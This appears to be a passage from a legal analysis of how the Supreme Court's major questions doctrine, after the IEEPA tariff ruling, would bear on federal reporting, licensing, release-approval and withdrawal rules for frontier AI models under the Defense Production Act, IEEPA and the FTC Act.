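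Their disagreement would decide a case in which the words are broad but the context favors the agency. If Congress had just passed a broadly worded statute in response to the problem the agency was addressing, Barrett could find that enough. Gorsuch considers context too, but he would probably still object that the wording was too general. Levin calls Barrett's support for the doctrine "nominal at best", which is fair in one respect, because a doctrine that only helps to find the best reading cannot defeat an agency that already has it. But she voted for an opinion that required the President to show clear authorization, and her expectation that Congress decides large matters itself could easily tip a close case.

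### Kagan: ordinary interpretation

Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for special clarity in the tariff case because, she wrote, the President lost under the normal rules of statutory interpretation. She had dissented in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the power-plant case, and in the student-loan case because she thought the Court was using the doctrine to deny agencies broad powers that Congress had granted them.

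Her main argument was that tariffs don't fit among the powers IEEPA grants. The statute combines nine verbs, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", with 11 kinds of dealing, such as "importation" and "transfer", to make 99 possible actions. Apart from the disputed one, regulating importation, none of them raises revenue. A quota on imports or a quarantine would fit the list, because each restricts or controls foreign commerce, but a tariff would be "the odd man out". She added that, under the government's reading, a President could escape all the limits on rates, duration and procedure in the ordinary tariff statutes simply by identifying a foreign threat.

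Gorsuch accused Kagan of inconsistency because, he wrote, she had read broad words generously when the Biden administration relied on them and now read equally broad words narrowly. He also argued that she was applying the major questions doctrine without calling it that, since she considered how large and new the power was and whether Congress would be likely to delegate it. Kagan replied that she had not adopted the doctrine. She wrote that ordinary interpretation sometimes favors executive officials and sometimes does not, because Congress delegates in different ways.

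Levin found Gorsuch's charge odd for a similar reason. Kagan's and Gorsuch's methods share several considerations, but they lead to different results when a statute's words plainly cover a power that seems surprisingly large. Kagan would follow the words, as she did in her student-loan dissent, while Gorsuch would require clearer authorization.

Jackson wrote a separate opinion about legislative history. She thought the best evidence of what Congress wanted was the House and Senate committee reports, which described IEEPA as a power to control or freeze foreign-owned property. Kagan cited the same reports in a footnote. A committee report explaining that an AI bill was meant to allow licensing could therefore influence at least three justices, though Gorsuch and Kavanaugh both object to relying on legislative history.

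### Kavanaugh: clear enough, and foreign affairs are different

Justice Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Thomas and Alito, and Thomas also wrote alone about the nondelegation doctrine. Kavanaugh described himself as a strong supporter of the major questions doctrine and agreed with Gorsuch that it goes beyond routine interpretation. He also agreed that the tariffs were major, but he thought Congress had clearly authorized them.

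Congress need not name the specific power, in his view. He asks four questions instead:

- Has the official discovered an unexpected power in an old statute?
- How has the executive branch read the statute in the past?
- Does the power match the official's usual work and expertise?
- Is the statutory language oblique or cryptic?

Kavanaugh found that all four favored the President. Tariffs had been a common way of regulating imports since the founding. In 1971 President Nixon put a 10 percent tariff on almost all imports. The government later defended the tariff under IEEPA's predecessor, which contained the same phrase, "regulate ... importation", and a court upheld it in 1975. A year later the Supreme Court allowed President Ford to charge fees on imported oil under a statute that let him "adjust" imports. Congress reused the predecessor's phrase in IEEPA in 1977, when anyone following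 the subject would have known that the government had used it to defend a tariff. Kavanaugh also thought it made little sense that a President could ban all products from China but not charge a $1 tariff on them.

The majority gave these precedents much less weight. It regarded the 1975 ruling as one limited decision by a specialized lower court, and it noted that the oil statute had broader language and explicitly mentioned duties. Gorsuch found that only one of Kavanaugh's four questions, the one about expertise, favored the President. The two justices accept nearly the same test but reached opposite answers on the same record, mainly because they disagreed about how much historical support one Nixon tariff provides.

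Kavanaugh's second argument was that the major questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs statutes at all, which would have made it unnecessary to ask whether the authorization was clear enough. The Court had never applied the doctrine to such a statute, he wrote. The doctrine assumes that Congress prefers to make major decisions itself, but in foreign affairs Congress often deliberately gives the President wide discretion. He cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court held that a general authorization to use military force allowed the detention of an American who had fought with the Taliban, though Congress had not mentioned detention. He also cited *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although no statute specifically authorized it.

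Gorsuch distinguished both cases on the ground that the President had some constitutional power of his own, over war in the first and over agreements with foreign governments in the second. A President imposing peacetime tariffs has only the power Congress gives him.

### Emergencies, foreign affairs and the President

The government had also asked for an exception for emergency statutes, which are meant to let officials respond to unforeseen events. Roberts rejected it, repeating a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies" and noting that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, including the first, from the Iranian hostage crisis more than 40 years ago. Only three justices joined this passage, but Roberts had already rejected nearly the same argument for a majority in the student-loan case. An agency that relies on an emergency statute to control AI should therefore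 not expect a more lenient test for that reason alone.

Roberts's reasoning on foreign affairs was narrower. He accepted that the President has some independent power in that field and that Congress may want to give him flexibility. But he reasoned that a foreign affairs exception made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He left open whether an exception might apply to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

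For those other powers, Gorsuch proposed applying the doctrine normally when the President has only delegated power, perhaps with less force when he and Congress both have constitutional authority over the subject, and not at all when he uses only powers of his own. Kavanaugh objected that nobody has a settled way to identify a President's "inherent" or "independent" powers, and he predicted chaos if the doctrine depended on them.

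In earlier cases, the Court had mostly reviewed decisions by agencies and cabinet secretaries. The plurality applied the doctrine to the President as well, without discussing whether his office should make a difference. Kavanaugh likewise described the doctrine as a limit on the whole executive branch. An AI licensing order would be unlikely to escape the doctrine just because the White House issued it in the President's name rather than through the Commerce Department.

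Six justices accept the major questions doctrine in some form for domestic regulations, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett have applied it to a foreign affairs statute. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito would exempt such statutes, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson do not use the doctrine. If a President defended a control on foreign access to AI models, a majority might therefore not require especially clear authorization. He could still lose, as Trump did, if the three liberal justices concluded that the statute did not authorize the control and at least two others agreed.

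### How far the ruling reaches beyond tariffs

Much of the decision depends on the taxing power. The Supreme Court devoted a section to why the framers gave that power to Congress alone, and the plurality thought that the major questions doctrine applied "with particular force" to the power of the purse. The reading of "regulate" that six justices joined also rests on the difference between regulating something and taxing it.

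A license requirement or deployment ban for AI models would raise no revenue, so this part of the ruling would not count against it. The ruling might even help the government, because the majority gave blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what IEEPA allows. IEEPA also lets the President act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise". A license fee high enough to raise substantial revenue would be much closer to a tariff.

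The plurality's reasoning is harder to limit. Kavanaugh pointed out that import quotas rest on the same two words as the tariffs and can have even larger economic effects, so the plurality's approach would presumably rule them out too. Kagan's approach would not, because she named quotas as something the phrase naturally covers. Roberts did not say how he would decide a case about quotas, and the same uncertainty applies to any other sweeping control that is not a tax.

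*Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) applies Gorsuch's test to other fields. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and the President has no power of his own to stop a private company from selling abroad. Export controls on civilian computing technology are therefore vulnerable to the doctrine, much as tariffs were. Controls on technology with clear military uses are safer, because the President is also commander in chief. Del Terzo thinks reviews of foreign takeovers are also safer, for a similar reason.

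Frontier models do not fit neatly into either group, because the same model can write marketing copy and find security flaws in a military network. Del Terzo chose Gorsuch's test because it yields predictions, but acknowledges that Barrett's approach may prevail. Roberts's opinion is consistent with the test but does not adopt it, so it is safest to treat these predictions as a guide to Gorsuch's vote.

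### Applying the accounts to an AI clause

Suppose a statute provides that "the Secretary may regulate transactions in advanced computing technology". The Secretary of Commerce then issues a rule requiring developers to get a license before selling access to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Assume a court considers this power major.

The clause covers only transactions. Selling access to a model is a transaction, but training one for a company's own use is not, and giving one away might not be either. The court would also have to decide whether "technology" includes a model as well as the chips that run it.

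Kagan would probably uphold the license requirement for sales. Officials commonly regulate an activity by requiring permission for it, so licensing fits the ordinary meaning of "regulate" better than taxing did. But she would first check the rest of the statute. If another section let the Secretary license only certain chips, after a public hearing and under stated criteria, a general power to license anything would make those limits pointless. In that case, she might reject the rule for the same reason she rejected the tariffs.

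Barrett's vote would depend on how much power a reasonable reader would think Congress had given the agency. If Congress passed the clause after a public debate about dangerous AI models, and assigned it to officials who already ran a licensing system, the broad wording might be enough. If the rest of the statute dealt with fraud and record-keeping in the computer industry, a licensing system for AI models would more likely seem to exceed what Congress authorized, like the babysitter's trip to the amusement park in her Biden v. Nebraska concurrence.

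Kavanaugh would first ask who the buyers are. If the clause covered only transactions with foreigners, he would probably treat it as a foreign affairs statute, read it without the doctrine and uphold the rule, since governments have long used licenses to control foreign trade. For sales within the United States, he would ask his four questions. The rule would be at serious risk if the clause had stood for 30 years without any Secretary requiring a license. It would have a better chance if the clause were recent, especially if licensing was already a familiar way to regulate such sales when Congress passed it.

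Gorsuch would almost certainly reject the domestic rule, because "regulate" is the word he found too general in IEEPA. He would want Congress to have written something like "require a license for the sale of AI models". Even that wording might not let a Secretary refuse every application. In the Alabama liquor case that Gorsuch cites, a town with express power to license lost because it had used that power to impose a ban.

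Roberts has not chosen between Gorsuch's account and Barrett's. In the tariff case he compared IEEPA with other statutes in which Congress had granted the same power. That comparison would hurt the Secretary here, because Congress put the word "licenses" into IEEPA and the invented clause leaves it out. But Roberts and Kavanaugh both accepted similarly general wording in the case about vaccines for health workers. If Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson accepted the license rule, the Secretary would need two more votes, most likely from among Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh.

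## Whether controls on frontier AI would count as major

The last example assumed that a court would call an AI licensing rule major. Whether a court would really do so depends largely on which control the agency chooses. Suppose an agency takes one of these measures:

- It requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations.
- It requires a license before such a run begins.
- It requires approval before a developer releases the resulting model.
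- It orders a developer to withdraw a model that people already use.

Under the Supreme Court's past decisions, the reporting rule is probably not major, while the training license and the release approval probably are. Whether the withdrawal order is major is harder to predict, because the agency could defend it by claiming either a narrow power or a very broad one.

### What commentators predict

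Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider a system in which developers need government approval to train a model, publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or sell access to it. They have "no doubt" that the major questions doctrine would apply, and cite private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing agency may restrict frontier models in general. Congress would have to grant that power clearly, though in their view the statute need not list each policy.

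Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and a colleague were less certain in the 2023 Brookings commentary. They noted that Justice Gorsuch would apply the doctrine to rules requiring "billions of dollars in spending by private persons or entities", and thought many decisions by a new AI regulator would qualify. They warned that even a Federal Trade Commission case against a company that broke its voluntary safety commitments might fail. They suggested that federal, state and local governments instead buy AI services only from companies that kept those commitments, and said a court would find it hard to intervene in those purchases.

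Wheeler and his co-author also mentioned, with what they called heavy irony, the hope that the doctrine was merely a partisan weapon against Democratic policies. In that case, AI regulation might escape the doctrine because it had support in both parties. The tariff decision has made that theory harder to believe, since three conservative justices applied the doctrine to a Republican President.

More recent commentary is also pessimistic about agencies' chances. The law firm MBHB analyzes federal AI policy in *Constitutional Collision* and expects courts to be skeptical of agencies that base AI rules on statutes as old as the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026), who teaches law at the University of Arkansas, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating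 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Most of these predictions concern approval systems or AI regulation in general. They are less useful for judging a reporting rule, which leaves a developer free to train and release any model it chooses.

### The case for calling AI controls major

The argument that the doctrine applies has four premises:

1. AI has vast economic and political significance.
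2. Power over frontier models amounts to power over much of that industry, even if only a few companies train them.
3. No agency has used such a power before.
4. Congress is still deciding whether to grant it.

AI's significance is hard to dispute. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, though a US court would be more interested in the number of American users.

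AI has also become politically contentious. In the summer of 2026, 77 companies and organizations signed a letter asking Washington to avoid broad or premature restrictions on open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. Masnick (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the chipmaker Nvidia had organized the letter. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it came out, which left Anthropic as the main holdout among the leading developers.

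The other premises are more doubtful, and each is stronger for some of the four measures than for others.

### The value of the industry or the effect of the rule

Mark and Scher cite the amount invested in AI. But a rule can cost very little even when it covers an enormous industry, so it matters whether one measures the size of the industry or the cost of the rule.

Some case law supports looking at the industry. In the tobacco case, Justice O'Connor noted that the FDA was claiming power over an industry that made up a significant portion of the American economy. Katherine Polk Failla (2024), a trial judge in New York, later used the same comparison in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, of breaking the securities laws, and Coinbase replied that regulating crypto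 was a major question. Failla let most of the case go ahead.

Fintech and Digital Assets' *Ruling for SEC Clears Path for Continued Litigation in SEC v. Coinbase* (2024) quotes the judge's view that the crypto industry was "certainly sizable and important" but could not compare with the industries in the Supreme Court's cases. She added that the securities industries, over which Congress had expressly given the SEC authority, were larger still. Fortune (2024) reported that she found crypto was not a portion of the economy with vast economic and political significance.

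The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a new industry can be large and controversial without triggering the doctrine. It would most help an agency that already supervises a large field and concludes that some AI products fall within it. An agency that wanted to license AI models as such would have no larger field to rely on. AI developers also spend so much that a judge comparing industries might well decide differently for AI.

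The value of the regulated industry is a poor test by itself, because it would make nearly every rule for banks or carmakers major. The car industry is huge, yet the Supreme Court described greenhouse gas standards for new cars as a modest step. The dollar figures the Court has stressed usually measure the effect of the agency's action, such as the amount of student debt it would cancel.

The size of an industry matters more when the agency claims power to decide whether that industry may sell its products at all. O'Connor also noted the FDA's claim that it could ban cigarettes, and Chief Justice Roberts worried that the EPA could eventually force coal plants to stop generating. Requiring a license for frontier models raises the same concern because the agency could refuse the license, but requiring developers to file reports does not.

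### Rules that bind only a few companies

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under a 2023 presidential order that President Trump later revoked. In its Federal Register notice (2024), the department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, which covered very large computing clusters as well as AI models. According to Epoch, five US developers made up the frontier of AI computing in late 2025: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. California's law for models trained with more than 10^26 operations also applies to a "small but growing number of companies", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*.

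An agency would argue that a rule for 15 companies cannot be vast, and the greenhouse gas permit case partly supports that argument. In that case, the EPA lost its power over millions of smaller facilities but could still regulate the largest ones, which produced most of the emissions. A compute threshold likewise exempts small developers. But the comparison is imperfect because the large facilities already needed permits for other pollutants, whereas no AI developer needs a federal license to train a model.

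Regulating only a few companies has not protected agencies from the doctrine before. A few manufacturers made most American cigarettes, and the Court still called the tobacco case extraordinary. The Court has also considered people whom a rule affects indirectly. In the student-loan case, it looked at the program's full cost to the public, though the Secretary's action changed only the borrowers' obligations.

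Those indirect effects differ greatly among the AI measures. Users lose nothing when OpenAI files a report with the government. If an agency refuses to let OpenAI release a model, users have to keep using the old one. They lose most when an agency withdraws a model they have built into their work.

### What happens as ordinary models pass the threshold

When the Commerce Department proposed its rule in September 2024, the threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all" models in use. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above it. Epoch's list from around the middle of 2025 had 33 models above 10^25 operations but only two above 10^26, and the estimate for one of those two, Claude Opus 4, was speculative.

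The number is likely to grow quickly, because training runs keep getting larger. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. These forecasts, all made in 2025, give a sense of the scale:

| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, middle estimate | Start of 2027 | About 30 |
| Epoch AI, low and high scenarios | 2027 | About 10 and 80 |
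| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Epoch AI, middle estimate | 2030 | 235 |
| Epoch AI, low and high scenarios | 2030 | 61 and 528 |

The Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which counts only notable, publicly known models. It also counts a model and its later refinements as one, so a rule that treated each refined version as a separate model could cover many more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) likewise projects that each year will add more models than the year before.

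For a reporting rule, this growth would make little legal difference. The Commerce Department estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, which is about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. If 100 companies eventually had to report, they would spend about 33,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost less than $7 million, a trivial amount compared with the sums in the Supreme Court's cases.

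A license requirement would change much more. In 2024 it would have covered only the few companies developing the most powerful models. By 2030, under the same numerical threshold, start-ups and university laboratories could need permission for models well behind the frontier, and the rule would begin to resemble a general licensing system for software. A company founded by then might still be able to file a timely challenge. The Court has not settled whether a modest rule can become major as its reach grows, but an agency's lawyers would prefer to defend the rule while it covers few developers.

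Raising the threshold would slow that growth. The Commerce Department planned to update its threshold as technology advanced. An agency that set its own threshold can usually raise it by amending its rule, but an agency cannot change a threshold set by statute, as the EPA learned in the greenhouse gas case.

From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must assess every year whether the 10^26 definition still describes the frontier, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department can only recommend a change, so the legislature would still have to pass it.

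### Whether agencies have done this before

The federal government has little experience licensing general-purpose AI models, but it has long required permission for dangerous or complicated products. Mark and Scher use three examples as models for AI. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs, the FDA reviews medicines before and during human trials, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues permits to build and operate reactors. These examples show that licensing is a normal way to regulate, but Congress set up each system for a particular industry, so they are a limited guide to whether an agency could start licensing AI on its own initiative.

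The Trump administration could point to two developments in 2026. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The administration has also prepared a framework for advanced models, following an executive order issued that month. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system, but the administration had not published it as of mid-October. A practice that is a few months old and partly secret is weak evidence that agencies have traditionally held this power. A court might even treat it as evidence that the government has only just started to claim it.

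### Pending bills as evidence

In *West Virginia*, Roberts treated Congress's rejection of similar bills as evidence against the EPA's claim of authority, and a developer challenging an AI control would have several recent bills to cite. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 figure. Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. That bill has sponsors from both parties, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

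These bills are good evidence that AI policy is important, but much weaker evidence that Congress has reserved the decision for itself. Congress refused carbon-trading proposals over many years, but it has not yet voted on most of the AI bills. Some sponsors may also believe that an agency already has part of the power and want to make that power more secure.

The shutdown bill would weaken an agency's case most if the agency claimed the same power under an old statute. The agency's lawyers would have to explain why members of both parties thought a new law was necessary. The bills would matter less for a reporting rule, because a court that found the burden small would not need to treat the rule as an extraordinary question and ask who was supposed to decide it.

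### Comparing the four measures

*Major Floodgates* (Jacobi and Monast, 2024) found that the major questions doctrine gives lower courts many factors to consider but does not specify how much weight each one carries. Adding up the factors on a scorecard therefore cannot predict a ruling, though the scorecard does show where the measures differ.

| Indicator | Reports on training | License to train | Approval to release | Order to withdraw |
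|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $1 million a year at the 2024 estimate | Potentially billions, through delay or refusal | Potentially billions in delayed sales | Depends on the model; could be billions |
| People affected | A few companies | A few companies at first, users later | Everyone waiting for the model | Everyone using the model |
| Novelty | Low | High | High for AI, familiar elsewhere | High for AI, though product recalls are common |
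| Controversy | Modest | High | High | High |
| Agency expertise | Good match for Commerce | Weakest, because no model exists to test | Depends on the agency's testing staff | Strongest for a specific defect |
| Major? | Probably not | Probably | Very probably | Depends on the power claimed |

The proposed reporting rule would have required companies to notify the Commerce Department every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. The department has long surveyed industries that matter to national defense, and it had already sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. Mark and Scher note that nobody challenged the 2023 order in court before its repeal.

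The department classified the proposal as a "significant regulatory action", but that internal label does not bind a court. The greater risk is that a reporting rule could expand, since the proposal let officials ask about matters beyond the listed topics. If officials told companies to delay a training run until their answers were satisfactory, a court could fairly treat the rule as a licensing requirement.

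Most of the cost of a training license comes from delay. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, or about $12.5 billion a quarter. If a three-month wait left a tenth of that capacity idle, the company would waste $1.25 billion. The loss might be smaller, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or run experiments below the threshold. But an agency that can refuse a license can also stop the next generation of models altogether. It would have to decide before anyone could test the model, relying on predictions about abilities that even the developer may not foresee. The closest parallel is the Clean Power Plan, in which the EPA set the direction of a whole industry.

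An agency that approves models before release can examine the finished model, so its decision would rest on better evidence than a decision to license training. A court would also have less reason to doubt the agency's expertise if its staff already test models for dangerous abilities. But release approval ranks higher than a training license on cost and number of people affected, because it can keep a finished product from the public. One can argue that it is major without Mark and Scher's investment figure, because the agency would decide which new general-purpose models Americans may use, a power that no agency has openly exercised.

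An agency would naturally describe an order withdrawing a single model as a product recall. That description would be most convincing if the order identified a specific defect, let the developer fix it and fitted the agency's usual work. A medical device regulator, for instance, would not be claiming any unusual power if it ordered the recall of an AI diagnostic tool that gave dangerous advice. If an agency instead ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw its main model because the model was too capable, the agency would have to defend a power to remove from the market any model it considered too capable. The Court's concern about what the EPA might do next suggests that the Justices would judge that wider power as well as the single order.

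Withdrawal is even harder for open-weight models, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. An agency could order the developer to stop distributing the model, but that would achieve little. It could also try to stop everyone else from hosting and using the model, but that would affect far more people and provoke the companies that signed the open-weights letter. To avoid this problem, the agency would have to act before release through the approval requirement, which is more likely to be major.

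Any of these measures would also be more likely to count as major if the agency claimed that the measure overrode state AI laws. Intrusion on state matters is one of Gorsuch's triggers for the doctrine, and a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that courts might well apply the doctrine to an agency's claim that a federal statute displaces state law. Even the reporting rule, otherwise the safest of the four, could become a major question if the Commerce Department announced that companies filing federal reports no longer had to obey California's law.

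## Domestic statutes an agency might rely on

Officials seeking power over frontier models have mostly turned to three statutes: the Defense Production Act of 1950, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 and the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914. All three let the government demand information from companies. None mentions licensing AI models or taking them off the market, and only IEEPA comes close to allowing either, and then only for transactions that involve foreigners.

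### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) during the Korean War to let the President direct private industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the President obtain information and require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers them necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

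President Biden relied on the DPA in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring these reports quarterly.

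Rozenshtein (2026) recalls in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Republicans called the requirements "overreach". The legal objection was that Congress wrote the Act to help the government obtain supplies, not to supervise a technology sold mainly to civilians. Section 705 supports only reports that help officials administer the Act, and the government was not ordering or rationing AI models. A permanent duty to report every quarter also looks different from an occasional study of an industry.

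The Act's text offers good answers to most of this objection. The government can study industrial capacity without buying anything, and a power to require reports "by regulation" suggests that Congress expected some continuing duties. The Act also defines national defense to include emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so officials could reasonably ask whether a model helps people attack a power grid. The objection is stronger against questions that have little to do with defense, such as whether a model gives biased answers about job applicants. A court could strike those questions and leave the rest of the rule in place.

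No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had made its rule final. Another President could issue a similar order if the Act is in force. According to Rozenshtein, Congress had most recently extended it through September 2026, so its main powers now depend on a further extension. The reporting power might outlast the others, because section 705 continues it for two years after the Act lapses.

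### The 2026 threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, the Trump administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials gave the company until that Friday to agree, or they would invoke the Act and use the software anyway.

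Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the threat probably rested on Title I of the Act, which is far more coercive than the reporting power. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', a power officials use regularly. It also lets the President "require acceptance and performance" of contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers appropriate. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Courts have seldom had to decide how far the allocation power goes.

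The strength of the government's case would have depended on what it demanded. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the restrictions in Anthropic's contract, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed. Rozenshtein thinks the allocation language arguably favors the government in that case. An order to retrain Claude without its safety behavior would look much more like an order for a new product, and Commerce regulations normally let a company refuse orders for things it does not already supply. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that a power to compel new products "ought to be clearly stated in the law".

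Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and had chosen instead to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ban the government from using its products. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, say the threat was probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. It was unusual regulation because the government wanted the company to remove limits on its model rather than add them.

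Title I would be a poor basis for a license requirement or a deployment ban, because Congress designed it to get products to the government, not to keep them from everyone. The best argument for licensing would be that the allocation power lets officials treat computing capacity as a scarce resource and allow large training runs only on condition that the developer passed safety tests. But the Act limits control of the civilian market to materials that are scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and only when the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A President who rationed chips because he thought the resulting models were too dangerous would be using a power over shortages for a different purpose. A court that considered the measure a major question would probably not accept the Act's word "conditions" as clear authorization.

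### IEEPA: foreign customers and foreign technology

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is a stronger basis for restrictions, but only when a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorize taxes but accepted that it lets the President block and prohibit transactions. IEEPA also lets him require anyone to "keep a full record of" covered transactions and report on them.

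The Commerce Department relied on IEEPA when it proposed customer-identification rules for cloud computing in January 2024. A developer can train a large model on computers rented from a US cloud company without buying any chips. The proposed rule would have required such companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and to report when a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The department could also have restricted accounts held by certain customers or in certain countries.

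Two presidential orders led to the proposal. In January 2021, Trump ordered identity checks under an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks, and Biden's 2023 order added the AI reports. The department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, but Trump's 2021 order remained in place.

Renting a computer to a foreign customer is plainly a transaction in which a foreigner has an interest, so both the identity checks and the reports fit the Act well. But a cloud company has to check its American customers too, because it cannot otherwise know which customers are foreign. A court would probably accept brief checks of Americans as incidental, but it would be less likely to accept a rule that made them disclose what they were training.

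The department's technology-supply-chain rules also rest on IEEPA. A 2019 order lets the department prohibit transactions in technology that poses an undue risk and comes from companies that a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia, owns, controls or can direct. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban US sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The rules expressly cover technology integral to AI, so the department could try the same approach against a Chinese model.

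That would be a real deployment ban, supported by precedent and statutory language. But IEEPA does not let the President regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, relying on the Act's exceptions for such materials and for personal communications. A user who downloads a Chinese model's weights could argue that the weights are information too. The government would reply that a model is a working product, like antivirus software. No court has decided the question for AI. Congress passed a statute aimed at TikTok in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

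IEEPA gives the government much less power over an American developer that sells to Americans. Officials might argue that foreign shareholders have an interest in the company's models, since courts have read "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. But many large American companies have foreign shareholders, so this reading would let the President require licenses across much of the domestic economy by declaring an emergency. A court would have good reason to treat that claim of power as a major question.

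### The Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in or affecting commerce. The FTC can enforce this prohibition against most companies that sell AI, with or without a foreign connection.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC could easily bring a deception case against a developer that advertised a model as safety-tested when it had not done the tests. A practice can be unfair without a false statement, but the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

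The FTC has already used these powers to stop companies from using particular AI systems. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed from users' photos, and in 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security. But the companies accepted those orders as settlements, so the orders are weak evidence of what a court would allow. In its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026), TechFreedom, a technology policy group, found no apparent decision on the merits in any of the FTC's consumer protection cases involving AI.

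The FTC's unfairness authority could support an order against a product with a known defect, such as an AI toy that encourages children to hurt themselves. It fits catastrophic risks less well, because the victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may not be the developer's customers, and because the FTC, to act before release, would have to prove that an injury that has never happened is likely. A general license requirement would be harder still to defend, because Congress left companies free to enter the market, and Section 5 prohibits bad conduct once they have done so but does not mention permission to enter.

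The FTC could issue a rule that defines unfair AI practices in advance, but *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, estimates that such rules take about seven years. The rule would also face a major questions challenge. NetChoice's *Privacy Bill Draft May Violate "Major Questions Doctrine"* objected to a privacy bill because it directed the FTC to write rules under Section 5's broad terms. That objection is weak against a new statute in which Congress expressly asks for privacy rules, but it would be much stronger if the FTC claimed authority to create an AI licensing system under wording that Congress last broadened in 1938.

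### Why information is easier to demand

Each of these statutes has a separate provision on collecting information. The DPA has section 705, IEEPA has its records clause, and section 6(b) of the FTC's statute lets the commission order companies to file special reports, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The commission used that power in January 2024 to question five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about AI partnerships, and in September 2025 to question seven companies about companion chatbots. An agency that asks for a report can therefore cite explicit statutory authority, while one that requires companies to get its permission often has to infer that power from more general language.

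Courts have long applied a lenient test to agency demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), which concerned reports to the FTC, the Supreme Court said it was enough that the inquiry was within the agency's authority, the demand was not too indefinite and the information was reasonably relevant. The Court accepted that an agency may investigate merely to check that companies are obeying the law.

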